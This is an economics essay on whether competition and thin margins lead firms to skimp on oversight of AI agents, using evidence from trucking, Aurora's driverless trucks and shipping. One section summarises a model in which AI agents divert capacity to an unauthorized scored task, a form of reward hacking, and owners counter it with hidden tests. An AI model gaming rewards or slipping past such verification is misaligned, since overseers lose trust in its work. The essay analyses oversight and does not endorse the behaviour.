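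Agents may also reduce the money available for review. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push the price of easily measured work toward the cost of the computing needed to do it. If the price in the example fell from $5.00 to $1.00, a 4% margin would be four cents, and targeted review would cost more than the profit. A reviewer's time costs the same whatever the customer pays, and it may become more expensive, since the wages of experts who can check agents could rise as routine work gets cheaper. Catalini and colleagues warn that this would tempt companies to automate high-stakes tasks without review, unless the experts can use AI to work much faster.

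### What a careless firm has to lose

Customers who can't see oversight before they buy may still find out afterward that it was lacking, and leave. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out when that threat is enough to stop a firm from cheating. They assume that no court enforces promises about quality, that managers care only about money, and that buyers can't check quality in advance beyond some minimum. They also assume, in the buyers' favor, that if a firm cheats even one customer, all customers know by the next purchase and none of them ever trusts it with high-quality work again.

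Even then, the threat of losing customers does not deter cheating at the perfectly competitive price. That price just covers the cost of honest production, so an honest firm loses no profit when its customers leave. A firm that delivers low quality at the high-quality price makes a profit at least once. Every firm would therefore cheat. Buyers would expect this and pay only for the minimum quality, so nobody would supply anything better.

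Buyers have to pay a higher price to make honesty worthwhile for the firm. Klein and Leffler show that the extra profit has to give the firm a normal return on the money it could have made by cheating. At an interest rate of 5%, a firm that could make $100 by cheating once needs roughly $5 of extra profit in every later period. The premium has to be larger when interest rates are higher. It also has to be larger when buyers forget or share information poorly, because a cheating firm can then keep finding customers who don't know it cheated.

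Klein and Leffler assume that buyers will refuse any offer below the honest price because such an offer must be a trick. But Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, found that competition for market share can eliminate the premium, and that a market in which firms supply high quality may not be sustainable.

A simplified version of Klein and Leffler's argument gives a figure for the margin a firm needs. Let *m* be the firm's margin per case after paying for review, *c* the saving per case from skipping review, *r* the discount rate, and *q* the yearly chance that customers discover the skipping and all leave. For each case it handles per year, a firm that always reviews has future profits worth *m*/*r* today. A firm that skips review earns *m* + *c* until its customers leave, which is worth (*m* + *c*)/(*r* + *q*). Reviewing is at least as profitable if

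*m* ≥ *c* × *r*/*q*

With a discount rate of 10%, the firm in the example needs these margins:

| Review at stake | Saving from skipping it | Margin needed if *q* is 20% | Margin needed if *q* is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | $0.60 | $0.30 (6% of the price) | $3.00 (60%) |
| The flagged tenth | $0.06 | $0.03 (0.6%) | $0.30 (6%) |

The firm earns 14 cents per case if it alone pays for targeted review, and 20 cents if the market price covers the cost. Either margin is enough when customers have a 20% chance per year of finding out, but not when the chance is 2%. Full review fails in both columns. A firm with the 0.4% margin of truckload carriers would earn two cents on a $5.00 case, less than the smallest figure in the table. With Teleperformance's 10.5% margin, it would earn more than 50 cents, enough for everything except full review at a 2% chance.

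These figures overstate the effect of reputation because they assume that a firm that reviews never loses its customers, whereas targeted review in the example stops only 56% of errors. If customers leave in proportion to the errors they suffer, a 20% yearly chance of losing them for the careless firm implies an 8.8% chance for the careful one. If *q*₀ is the careful firm's chance, the margin it needs becomes *c*(*r* + *q*₀)/(*q* − *q*₀). For targeted review, the required margin rises from three cents to ten, or from 30 cents to 58 when the careless firm's chance is 2%.

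A firm close to failure needs an even higher margin, because it may not survive to collect future profits. A 20% yearly chance of closing for unrelated reasons has the same effect as raising the discount rate from 10% to 30%, which triples every margin in the table. Klein and Leffler discuss the extreme case, in which everyone knows when the firm will close. Buyers expect low quality in the last period because the firm has no future sales to lose. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier period, so buyers expect low quality from the start.

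Having to pay damages makes it easier for a firm to keep its reviewers. Suppose the firm pays directly for 5% of the harm, not counting any customers it loses. Skipping targeted review then saves it 1.8 cents instead of six, and the margin it needs to justify keeping the review, at a 2% chance of discovery, falls from 30 cents to nine. If its margin is between those two figures, the firm needs both the damages and the fear of losing customers to make the review worthwhile.

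A firm with a low margin in its accounts may still have a lot to lose. Klein and Leffler expect firms to compete away the extra profit by investing in things that become worthless if customers leave, such as a brand name. The investment serves as collateral for the firm's promises, even though its profits look ordinary. An outsourcer that has spent months connecting its systems to a client's and training staff on the client's products has collateral of this kind. Trucks are weaker collateral because a carrier can sell them if its customers leave.

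Reputation does not protect third parties, because they are not customers. A motorist injured by a driverless truck doesn't buy freight services, and the shipper whose goods arrived on time may never hear about the accident. A carrier could therefore take care to avoid late deliveries but neglect strangers' safety without giving its customers any reason to complain. Similarly, a shopper who is wrongly refused a refund is the shop's customer, so the outsourcer is punished only if the shop notices and cares. For this sort of harm, *q* may be close to zero, and no realistic margin is then large enough to justify the oversight. The threat of a lawsuit can provide the missing incentive, but not if the firm is too poor to pay damages.

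### Reasons to expect enough oversight

Many errors cost the firm itself money. If an agent pays a supplier twice or books a truck at the wrong rate, the firm bears all of the harm, and six cents of targeted review saves it 84 cents at any margin. Catching such errors is more urgent when margins are thin, because a firm that earns 20 cents per case needs the profit from 1,500 cases to make up for one $300 mistake. Commodity firms should therefore be quick to buy monitoring that finds overpayments. They have less reason to buy monitoring that finds wrongly refused refunds, because the firm keeps the money when it refuses a refund.

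Large buyers can also audit their suppliers. Suppose a client buys 100,000 cases a year for $500,000 and has its own staff recheck 5,000 of them at random, at 60 cents each. For $3,000, or 0.6% of the contract, it would expect to find about 18 errors if the supplier did no review and about eight if the supplier used targeted review. That difference is usually enough to tell the two apart. A client with 2,000 cases could recheck all of them for $1,200, or 12% of its $10,000 contract. It would expect to find about seven errors with no review and three with targeted review, a difference that chance alone could produce. Small clients may still benefit from large clients' audits if the supplier uses the same reviewers for everyone, but the supplier could save its reviewers for the clients that check.

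Hörner (2002), in *Reputation and Competition*, argues that competition can itself encourage effort. In his model, customers see only an unreliable sign of a firm's effort. Disappointed customers can switch to rivals, so good firms work hard for fear of losing them. However, customers also leave good firms that have had bad luck, and those firms leave the market. Firms in this model have a valuable reputation to protect, which they would not have at the perfectly competitive price that Klein and Leffler describe.

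A careful firm might also use its record to attract customers. Catalini and colleagues predict that markets left alone will neglect verification, yet they advise companies to invest in it as their most defensible technology. When every firm can rent the same agent, a supplier can stand out by guaranteeing the result, but the buyer has to believe the guarantee. Hadfield and Koh note that records of past behavior let future trading partners punish bad conduct. They also cite research in which buyers concentrate on a few suppliers with long, favorable records, and other research in which cooperation breaks down because participants can manipulate their records. A new firm that reviews carefully would have no record to show and would have to pay its reviewers for some time before customers could see the difference.

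### When more verification does not help

Firms could also spend too much on verification. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which agents divide a firm's AI capacity between useful work and an unauthorized task that earns them a score, as in reward hacking. The more capacity agents divert, the greater the chance of an economy-wide loss. Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, which reduces the agents' incentive to chase the score.

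If one owner verifies more, its agents do more useful work while wages stay the same. If all owners verify more, total output grows and firms compete for the same workers, which raises wages. Useful AI work then earns less than each owner expected. Pinter's agents care partly about their firm's profit, so this also gives them less reason to do the work, which undoes part of the improvement. Without the risk of an economy-wide loss, a small coordinated cut in verification would make people better off. With that risk, verification has a further benefit that no single owner takes into account, and buying more could be good or bad overall, so owners do not necessarily buy too little.

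Pinter finds a clearer gain from changing the mix of spending. Suppose all firms move a little money from AI capacity to verification. They have slightly less capacity, but their agents divert less of it, so useful output stays about the same. The chance of an economy-wide loss falls, and people are better off. No firm would make the move alone, because each has already chosen its most profitable mix. A call center could make the equivalent change by running somewhat fewer AI agents and watching them better, rather than adding reviewers to an unchanged number of agents.

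The model is about agents that pursue a goal of their own, so it applies less to ordinary mistakes. The wage effect also depends on a fixed supply of workers. That effect would probably be small if only one industry verified more, since a call center can recruit from shops and offices. The size of the economy-wide risk is uncertain too. Pinter asked four AI models for plausible values, and their central answers implied that agents would divert 1% to 7% of capacity, with a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of an economy-wide loss in a year. These are guesses, and some of the AI models' more pessimistic scenarios implied far greater risks.

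Pinter's result is a good reason not to assume that every market underinvests. It is a much weaker objection to the earlier example, in which a firm with a harm share of 5% skips six cents of review and leaves other people with 80 cents of harm.

### What firms report about their own choices

Surveys suggest that many companies already let AI systems act without review, although the figures vary a great deal. In August 2026, the technology outlet VentureBeat asked 140 of its readers and panel members whether they let agents change live software based on automated tests alone. Among those whose organizations use autonomous agents, 32% already allowed this for some low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% were building systems to allow it within a year (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). The combined figure of 56% was down from 75% in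 July, while the share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

That is a large change for one month, and VentureBeat surveyed different volunteers each time. In August, more of the respondents had the final say on AI purchases, but the figure also fell within that group, from 88% to 61%. The figure was about two-thirds in an earlier wave, according to Machine Learning Times. With such small groups of volunteers, some of the movement is probably noise.

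Firms may have become more cautious because of painful experience, though the survey doesn't establish this. Among respondents who test their AI systems before release, 61% said that at least one had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers in the past year. Firms that bring back human review after such failures fit the optimistic arguments, since a failure that customers can see hurts the firm. Asked which kind of spending on reliability would grow most, 30% chose human review and 26% chose tools for observing systems in live use, but Plumb notes that these answers don't show how companies divide their budgets.

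A much larger survey covered 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). More than half said their teams' AI systems could act within set rules without routine review, or complete whole processes with no human approval. The share was highest for chatbots and virtual agents, at 59%. Forty-five percent believed their staff used AI output without checking it. The respondents were describing their own teams and may not know exactly what those teams do. Routine review is also not always worth its cost, for instance for a chatbot that only gives out opening hours.

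Other surveys suggest that organizations are more cautious about agents. In a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% confined them to supervised or less important work (Fortune, 2025). Two companies that sell automation and cloud services paid for that survey, and it is old for such a fast-changing field. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) describes a more recent survey of 1,100 developers and other technology workers by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Use of agents at work had risen sharply over the year, but most organizations still limited what agents could do alone.

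A direct test of the thin-margin argument would compare spending on review at firms with high and low margins. The closest comparison in Pogorelec's report is by company size. Among companies with revenue between $500 million and $5 billion, 90% said they needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, compared with 70% of larger companies. Smaller companies may have less money for oversight, but they may also have started later.

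The same survey offers some evidence of competitive pressure. It found that 87% of respondents thought their company had to authorize AI projects faster to stay competitive. Of that group, 91% also said their company had to approve, monitor and control AI more effectively. Better software might provide both speed and control. Without it, these managers would have to slow down to get the control they want, and most seem to believe that a company that slows down alone will lose business.

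## Evidence from trucking

Since the 1980s, researchers have compared the financial accounts of US trucking companies with their safety records. These studies cover hundreds of carriers that do similar work at different margins, so they test, better than any survey of AI users, whether low profits lead firms to neglect safety. Loss-making carriers seem to have more crashes, but the link is weak and doesn't appear in every study.

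### Deregulation and its effect on safety

From 1935, the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal regulator, decided which trucking companies could carry freight between states and controlled their rates. The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 made it much easier for new carriers to enter and let existing ones change their rates by up to 10% on their own. Real freight rates fell, many small firms entered and the industry's profits dropped sharply (Dammen 2005, *The Effects of Safety Practices, Technology Adoption, and Firm Characteristics*).

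Many people expected carriers to cut corners on maintenance and safety, but some cuts might have been reasonable. Dammen cites a 1968 article by Lave, who argued that transport can be too safe, and notes that high regulated rates may have led carriers to spend more on safety than they would have in a competitive market. If that spending cost more than the harm it prevented, cutting it was not underinvestment.

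National accident figures can't show whether deregulation made trucking less safe, because Congress tightened safety law and trucks improved in the same decade. Congress began funding state inspection programs in 1982, called for fitness standards for carriers in 1984 and barred drivers from holding licenses from more than one state in 1986. Of the studies Dammen reviews, one found that safety in California improved after deregulation, while another found that safety kept improving but more slowly than before. Dammen cautiously concludes that deregulation had little or no effect on safety. Competition may still have made some carriers less safe while better laws and trucks more than made up for it.

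The clearest warning sign was the high accident rate among new carriers. In a study by Corsi and Fanara that Dammen describes, carriers that entered between 1980 and 1984 had accident rates 27% to 33% above the average for established carriers, and the newest had rates nearly 70% above it. New firms often had little money, but they also often had new managers and young drivers, so inexperience may explain much of the difference.

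### Whether poorer carriers have more crashes

The GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, tried to build an early-warning system that would identify unsafe carriers from their accounts (GAO 1991). The agency proposed five ways financial trouble could lead to crashes. A struggling carrier might hire worse drivers, pay so little that drivers broke the rules to earn more, give safety less attention, postpone maintenance, or switch to larger trucks with several trailers.

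GAO combined financial reports with federal safety audits from 1984 to 1986 for 637 carriers, mostly larger firms that haul other companies' freight. On five of seven financial ratios, the weakest carriers had the highest accident rates afterward. Carriers that had lost 0.3% or more on their equity had an accident rate 27% above the whole group's two years later. But the smallest carriers also had a rate 20% above the group's, so the 27% may partly reflect size if small carriers were more likely to lose money.

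A later federal study, *Motor Carrier Industry Profile* (Corsi, Barnard and Gibney, 2002), gave a more mixed result. It matched safety and financial records for about 700 carriers, including most of the industry's largest. Inspectors had recently reviewed 656 of them and rated 553 as satisfactory. The satisfactory carriers had an average margin of 3%, while the other 103 lost an average of 4% of revenue, a statistically significant difference.

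The link almost disappeared when Corsi and colleagues looked at separate measures of driver, vehicle and crash safety across all the carriers. None of these measures had a significant correlation with the ratio of costs to revenue. Carriers with a higher return on assets had better scores on every measure, but most of these correlations were also too weak to be significant. The correlation between return on assets and the overall accident score was −0.064, so returns accounted for about 0.4% of the variation in that score. An insurer or shipper could learn very little about how dangerous a carrier is from its profits.

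As competition increased after deregulation, the link between poor finances and accidents grew stronger at some types of trucking firms and weaker at others. *Economic regulation, work relations, and accident rates* (1992), a Virginia Tech dissertation, compared carriers in 1975–76 with carriers in 1985–86. It predicted that poor finances would lead to more preventable accidents after deregulation, except where union contracts stopped managers from changing work rules. As predicted, the link grew stronger among firms that relied on owner-operators, drivers who own their trucks. Contrary to the prediction, it also grew stronger among union firms and became weaker among nonunion firms, where managers should have had the most freedom to change work rules.

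Two other studies in Dammen's review also have conflicting results. Beard (1992) used roadside inspections to measure safety and found that more profitable carriers were safer. Chow (1989) found little connection between a carrier's financial condition and its safety activities, although financially stronger carriers replaced their equipment more often and used fewer owner-operators.

Accidents are easier to count in aviation, and Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) found that less profitable US airlines had higher accident rates, especially among smaller airlines. This makes it more plausible that the trucking link is real and that poor data obscures it. But passengers know which airline they are flying, and a crash makes national news, so airlines and trucking companies have different reasons to spend on safety.

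### Why the studies disagree

Standard economic theory does not predict that poorer firms will be less safe. In Dammen's model, as in the formula of Catalini and colleagues, a firm's profit doesn't affect how much safety it buys. Two carriers with the same accident costs should therefore buy the same amount of safety, even if one earns 10% on revenue and the other earns nothing. A lack of money affects safety only indirectly, for instance if a carrier can't borrow to replace its brakes or expects to close before a lawsuit reaches court. Researchers who compare financially healthy carriers with slightly less healthy ones may be looking in a range where finances have little effect on safety.

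Crashes also cause losses. If a truckload carrier's premium for liability and cargo insurance rose by 10% after a crash, it would add about 1.1 cents per mile at the industry's average premium, more than the 0.9 cents per mile that truckload carriers made in profit in 2025. Comparing crashes and profits in the same year doesn't show which came first. GAO reduced this problem by measuring accidents two years after the financial results, but chronically bad management could still cause both crashes and losses every year.

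Accident counts are also unreliable for all but the largest carriers. Suppose trucks average one crash per million miles, and a carrier runs 20 trucks for 100,000 miles each per year. It would average two crashes a year, or about two and a half if financial trouble raised its crash rate by 27%. But even without financial trouble, it would have three or more crashes in about a third of all years by chance. Researchers can pool many small carriers, but they need to know how far each one drives. GAO found that the Department of Transportation did not routinely collect mileage and recommended that it start. The department objected to the cost and burden.

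Some researchers count violations instead of crashes because violations are more common, but carriers with more violations don't always have more crashes. The National Academies' *Analysis of Carrier-Level Safety Data* (2024) examined 1,365 large US carriers, which operated about 615,000 trucks, between 2009 and 2022. Carriers that relied entirely on owner-operators had 32% more violations of the limits on working hours and 27% more maintenance violations than carriers that used only employees. Yet they had about 5% fewer injury crashes and 7% fewer crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, possibly because their drivers had more experience or easier routes.

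The same analysis suggests that year-to-year profits were unlikely to explain much about safety. For five of its six safety measures, including all three types of crash, more than 70% of the variation came from lasting differences between carriers. A carrier with a bad record in 2010 usually still had one in 2022, even though freight markets had good and bad years in between. Some of that persistence must come from hauling the same kind of freight on the same roads, and a carrier with persistently low profits could also be persistently unsafe. But a brief fall in profits probably doesn't make a careful carrier careless. If the same is true of AI agents, the oversight a firm sets up at the start may matter more than later changes in its margin.

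### Safety that carriers buy voluntarily

The National Academies analysis found that larger carriers had fewer violations and crashes per truck, after allowing for the type of freight, region and age of the carrier. Each doubling in size was associated with 14% fewer unsafe-driving violations per truck, so a carrier with 1,600 trucks would have about 45% fewer than one with 100. This is surprising in one respect, because large carriers have higher driver turnover, which is usually associated with more violations.

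Large carriers may have better routines, more inspections to prepare for and a more valuable reputation to protect. They can also learn more from their own records. A carrier with 20 trucks may wait many years to see whether a new warning system works. Under the assumptions above, one with 2,000 trucks would expect about 200 crashes a year and would notice a 27% change within months. Similarly, a large call center can measure whether reviewers are catching its agents' mistakes, while a small one has to rely on the software vendor's claims.

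Many of the safety measures available to carriers cost money every week, as human review of AI does. Dammen lists safety meetings, company speed limits, apprenticeships and a number that motorists can call to report bad driving. A 2003 study by Mejza and colleagues, which Dammen quotes, found that the safest carriers screened every new driver by the same standards, trained drivers before and after they started, and rewarded safe driving. None of these requires advanced technology, and a firm can drop any of them in a bad quarter without customers noticing.

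The number of crashes such practices prevent is hard to measure. Dammen points out that carriers may adopt them because they already have too many accidents. Suppose a carrier with twice the average crash rate installs cameras that cut its crashes by a third. Its rate would still be a third above average, so a simple comparison with other carriers would make it look as if cameras made trucks more dangerous. By contrast, the government's requirement that driving hours be logged electronically contributed to a substantial fall in violations of the limits on those hours across the industry.

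Carriers can also pay drivers more. In GAO's survey data, company drivers in the lowest pay group had about twice the odds of a recent citation or warning for speeding or exceeding the limits on working hours. Corsi and colleagues found that carriers spending a larger share of their costs on drivers' wages had better driver and vehicle scores. Neither result shows that a raise would prevent crashes, since better carriers may attract better drivers. The National Academies analysis could not test this directly because there is no public data on what each carrier pays.

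How carriers pay drivers may also matter. Truckload drivers usually earn a piece rate rather than an hourly wage, which gives them a reason to hurry. GAO cites a 1987 survey of long-distance drivers serving Florida in which at least 21% appeared to have schedules that required speeding. An employer can set schedules like these, or similarly demanding quotas for reviewers, and still truthfully say that its rules forbid rushing.

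Turnover is another likely route from thin margins to poor safety. The National Academies analysis gives annual driver turnover of about 90% at large truckload carriers and 12% at less-than-truckload carriers, which, as noted earlier, have much higher margins. Less-than-truckload drivers also have regular routes, so money explains only part of the difference. Other research in Dammen's review found that turnover significantly raises crash rates. A firm that can't afford to keep experienced people will struggle to keep good reviewers too.

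### Aurora and the observer in the cab

Driverless trucks are the closest thing trucking has to a deployed AI agent, and their errors at highway speed can kill people. In spring 2025, Aurora Innovation, a Pittsburgh company, began using its self-driving system, the Aurora Driver, to haul freight between Dallas and Houston with no one driving.

An observer had been riding in the back seat on some of those trips. Within weeks, the truck maker Paccar asked Aurora to put a person in the driver's seat because the trucks contained prototype parts. Aurora's chief executive, Urmson (2025), agreed in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* to move the observer to the front, but wrote that the company's testing showed this was unnecessary. He said the observer would not operate the truck and that Aurora's self-driving system, the Aurora Driver, would remain responsible for everything, including pulling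 over in an emergency.

The request came from a supplier, Paccar, which makes Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks and would presumably have suffered if one of them had been in a serious crash, whatever the cause. A supplier with a valuable brand can therefore insist on oversight that neither the operator nor its customers demand. It is less clear how much the observer improved safety. Someone who is told not to drive and watches a machine drive correctly for hours is likely to stop paying attention, as the testers of Anthropic's coding agent did. The observer also costs money that a driverless truck is supposed to save.

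Aurora got around the restriction by using another manufacturer's trucks. On July 22, 2026, it introduced second-generation trucks, based on International Motors' LT Series, that run without an observer. Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026) reports that an assistance specialist may still sit in the back on longer routes to help with problems such as a tire blowout, but not to watch the driving. Paccar does not yet plan to remove drivers from its own autonomous trucks, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). A developer that finds one partner's safety demands too strict can evidently look for another, although Aurora still works with Paccar on later models.

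Aurora had 25 trucks operating in late July, including a handful of the new ones, and planned to have about 200 by the end of 2026. Its driverless mileage passed 370,000 in April (Aurora, *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter*, 2026) and had reached 440,000 as of June (Paxton, *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, 2026). In its second-quarter results, Aurora (2026) reported no collisions "attributed" to the Aurora Driver. This is the company's own count, and it excludes any crash Aurora considers someone else's fault.

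Even on Aurora's count, 440,000 miles is too few to show that the trucks are safe. With no collisions in that distance, the true rate could still be almost seven per million miles, at 95% confidence. Aurora would need about three million miles without a collision to show that the rate is below one per million. It could soon reach that distance, since trucks running for the carrier Werner each average more than 4,000 miles a week, and 200 trucks at that pace would cover three million miles in under four weeks. Deaths are much rarer than collisions, so establishing the rate of deaths would take far longer. Most of the miles so far were also driven before the July launch, probably with an observer in the cab.

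### How remote assistance works

The trucks still rely on remote assistance, in which a person sends guidance when a driverless vehicle signals for help, but does not drive it. Aurora (2026) described how this works in a February 17 letter to Senator Edward Markey.

When the truck meets something that calls for human judgment, such as an unusual road closure, it sends a request to a specialist in Coppell, Texas, or in Pittsburgh. The specialist opens the assistance software, which starts recording the session under that person's user identity, and then sends the truck information or advice. The Aurora Driver follows the advice only if it can find a safe way to do so. The specialist cannot control the steering, brakes or accelerator. If nobody answers, the truck is supposed to make itself safe, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

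The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Aurora's Driverless Trucks Prep for April Milestone* (2025) describes a test in which an Aurora truck came upon a funeral procession, with a police officer on a motorcycle directing traffic. The truck slowed down and contacted a specialist, who looked at the scene and advised it to proceed.

This is a form of targeted review in which the agent chooses the cases. It works well when the truck detects its own uncertainty, but it doesn't help when the truck is wrong and detects no problem, because then it sends no request. The design also protects against bad advice, which the truck can reject, and against a lost connection. Aurora reviews recorded sessions to improve its product, and its rules require a safety analysis after a crash during a session. Those reviews could reveal errors that nobody noticed at the time, but only in trips where the truck had requested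 help.

The specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, alternating between three and four days a week. They must leave their workstations during breaks and may not use personal devices at work. They also receive training in managing fatigue. Applicants need a clean driving record and at least five years of driving history. These are serious precautions, but 12 hours is a long time to stay alert for occasional requests.

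Markey also asked how often trucks request help, how many specialists work at each site and how many vehicles each specialist handles. Aurora replied that the frequency varies, named the two sites without giving staff numbers and did not disclose the ratio of specialists to trucks. It called its operational details commercially sensitive and offered a private briefing. May Mobility, which runs driverless passenger vehicles, also declined to say how often its staff step in, arguing that such figures are not comparable between companies and could mislead. Both companies may have good commercial reasons for withholding this information, but without it shippers and motorists can't tell whether a service is well staffed.

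Aurora had been more open in February 2025, when the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette reported that the company's initial goal was for one person to monitor 10 trucks. The table uses invented figures to show what different ratios would cost. It assumes that a specialist costs $40 an hour, trucks travel at 60 miles an hour, and each truck needs five minutes of help once every 10 hours of driving.

| Trucks per specialist | Cost per mile | Chance that a lone specialist is busy when a truck asks |
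|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7 cents | 8% |
| 20 | 3.3 cents | 17% |
| 50 | 1.3 cents | 42% |
| 100 | 0.7 cents | 83% |

Going from 10 trucks per specialist to 20 would save 3.3 cents per mile, more than three times the profit truckload carriers made per mile in 2025. A carrier that employed its own specialists would therefore be under great pressure to assign more trucks to each one.

On an ordinary day, a large center can safely give each specialist more trucks than a small one can, so a high ratio of trucks to specialists need not mean poor oversight. With one specialist for 50 trucks, about 42% of requests would have to wait because that person was busy. With 10 specialists sharing 500 trucks, the ratio is the same, but only about 1% of requests would have to wait because all 10 would rarely be busy at once.

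On bad days, many trucks ask for help at once. If a storm made all 500 trucks ask for help three times as often, the 10 specialists could not keep up, and more and more trucks would be waiting or pulling over. A firm that staffed for the average day would save money until such a storm came. The firm and its customer would bear most of the cost of a late load, which gives the firm some reason to keep spare staff. But a truck stopped beside a freeway also endangers other drivers, which is why the law requires truckers to put out warning triangles.

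### When ordinary carriers own the trucks

Aurora pays for oversight with investors' money rather than from a carrier's thin margins. In the second quarter of 2026, it lost $270 million on $2 million of revenue. Investors are betting on a much larger business, which a fatal crash caused by its system could end, so Aurora has far more to lose from carelessness than its current revenue suggests. It had nearly $1.2 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, but it used $225 million of operating cash in that quarter alone. If the money ran low before the business became profitable, Aurora's incentives would start to resemble those of a carrier close to failure.

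Aurora's business model is due to change in 2027. The company now holds the operating authority, controls the trucks and insures them, according to the Chinese finance portal 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026). It aims to charge more than $2 per mile for this full service. Under the new model, customers will buy and manage the trucks and pay Aurora a subscription of more than 85 cents per mile for the driving system and related services. Hirschbach Motor Lines, one of the 60 largest US for-hire carriers, has signed a memorandum of understanding to buy 500 trucks, with deliveries from 2027.

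Remote assistance is probably among the related services, in which case the specialists will keep working for Aurora. That would be the safer arrangement. Moving from 10 trucks per specialist to 20 would save Aurora about 4% of its subscription price, which is tempting but not necessary for its survival. Aurora would also have the large pool of specialists that a small carrier lacks, and a crash at any one carrier would threaten its sales to all the others. The main danger is competition between developers. If several offered systems that carriers regarded as interchangeable, the subscription price would fall, and assistance staff would be one of the easier costs to cut without anyone noticing.

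Carriers that manage their own trucks would presumably take over other parts of oversight, such as maintenance, inspections and roadside help. In early 2025, Aurora's trucks needed on-site help on about one trip in five, and the company hoped to halve that by launch. Urmson told investors that each visit is expensive. A carrier earning less than a cent per mile would have good reason to delay replacing a worn sensor, much as GAO expected struggling carriers to delay replacing brakes and tires. The Aurora Driver could reduce the risk if it detected the fault and refused to drive, and a developer worried about its reputation would want it to.

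Trouble is probably more likely among second-hand buyers than among the first buyers. Hirschbach has a big fleet, as does McLane, a large distributor that already uses Aurora's trucks, and large carriers tend to have better safety records. The new hardware is meant to last a million miles, or about four and a half years at the rate Werner drives its trucks. If the first owners sell their trucks before then, small carriers with little money could be running driverless trucks by around 2030, with older sensors and fewer mechanics.

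## Evidence from shipping

A ship follows mainly the law of the country whose flag it flies, so its owner can choose much of the law that applies to it. A trucking company in Texas, by contrast, has to follow the same federal safety law as its rivals. Shipping therefore shows what happens when competing firms can pick a cheaper set of rules, and what it takes to stop them. The industry has also spent decades replacing crew with machines that the remaining crew have to watch.

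### How a shipowner chooses its rules

An open registry is a national ship register that accepts owners from other countries. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands run the largest. A Greek owner can register a ship in Panama, hire a crew from the Philippines and never send the ship to a Panamanian port. The registry earns fees from each ship, but an owner who finds its requirements expensive can switch to another registry. A country that required an extra officer on each ship would make its remaining fleet a little safer but lose fees as owners left.

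Most flag states have signed the same international conventions, so an owner who moves to a cheap flag usually saves money because the rules are enforced less strictly. *The Econometrics of Maritime Safety* (Knapp, 2007) describes an industry with a lot of international law and few ways to enforce it, which allows substandard ships to compete with better ones.

Classification societies are private organizations that survey ships and set technical standards for them. Flag states also authorize many of them to issue safety certificates. The shipowner pays for the survey, so the society may lose a customer if its surveyor insists on $500,000 of new steel. *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections* (Mejia, Cariou and Wolff, 2010) mentions "flag-hopping" and "class-hopping" as ways for owners to avoid controls. A firm that chose and paid the auditor of its AI agents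 would have similar power over the auditor.

The better societies do have a reputation to protect, since many insurers and cargo owners avoid ships classed by a poor one. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, also audits the societies' construction rules. In 2026 it confirmed that the rules of 14 organizations still met its standards, but asked Indonesia's BKI for a plan to correct one failing, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. Even when an audit finds a society's rules adequate, it can't establish that surveyors apply them strictly to a paying customer.

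The flag state also approves the smallest crew a ship may sail with. Suppose, using invented figures, that a small coastal ship takes in $5,000 a day and makes a 4% profit, or $200, and that another officer would cost $80,000 a year, or about $220 a day. If the flag state allows the ship to sail with only a master and one mate, each of them spends 12 hours a day on watch. A third officer would cut that to eight hours but cost more than the ship's entire profit. If one flag state required the third officer, the owner could look for another that didn't.

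### Whether a ship's flag predicts trouble

A ship's flag helps predict its condition, though less than the flag's reputation might suggest. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff analyzed 4,080 observations from the Swedish Maritime Administration between 1996 and 2001 in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*. The number of deficiencies inspectors found depended significantly on the ship's flag, but also on its age and type.

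Knapp used a much larger dataset of 183,000 inspections and 11,000 casualties, the industry's term for accidents to ships. A ship's flag was a valid predictor, but only one of many. Knapp recommends that inspectors also check whether a ship has recently changed owner or classification society, or lost its classification. If they do, an owner who switches to a more lenient society will draw their attention.

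Detentions, in which a port refuses to let a ship leave, are an imperfect measure of safety. Knapp found that regional differences in the chance of detention came mostly from the ports and how they treated deficiencies, not necessarily from the ships' age, size, flag, classification society or owner. Mejia and colleagues found something similar in 42,071 inspections by countries around the Indian Ocean from 2002 to 2009. Inspectors evidently find more of what they look for, since a deficiency recorded in Australia was 9.4 percentage points more likely to concern fire and safety equipment than one recorded in the comparison countries, after allowing for ship type and other factors.

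The same data offer little support for the idea that low profits cause neglect. The detention rate rose from 5.6% in 2002, a poor year for freight, to 10.0% in 2008, when bulk freight rates reached a record before collapsing in the autumn. If thin margins were the main cause, the detention rate should have fallen as owners grew richer. Inspectors may have become stricter, and high freight rates may have led owners to keep running old ships they would otherwise have scrapped. The detention rate for bulk carriers, which made up almost half the sample, stayed between 5% and 10% throughout.

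### How ports inspect foreign ships

Under port state control, countries inspect the foreign ships that visit their ports. Eight North Sea states signed the first agreement in 1978, and by 2010 nine regional groups covered almost all maritime countries.

Inspectors have too little time to board every ship, so they first rank arrivals by risk. Mejia and colleagues list the usual criteria, including the ship's type, age, flag and classification society, and the results of earlier inspections. For 2011, the group covering Europe and the North Atlantic planned to add the operating company's record. One ship's bad record can therefore bring inspectors to others that share its flag, classification society or operator.

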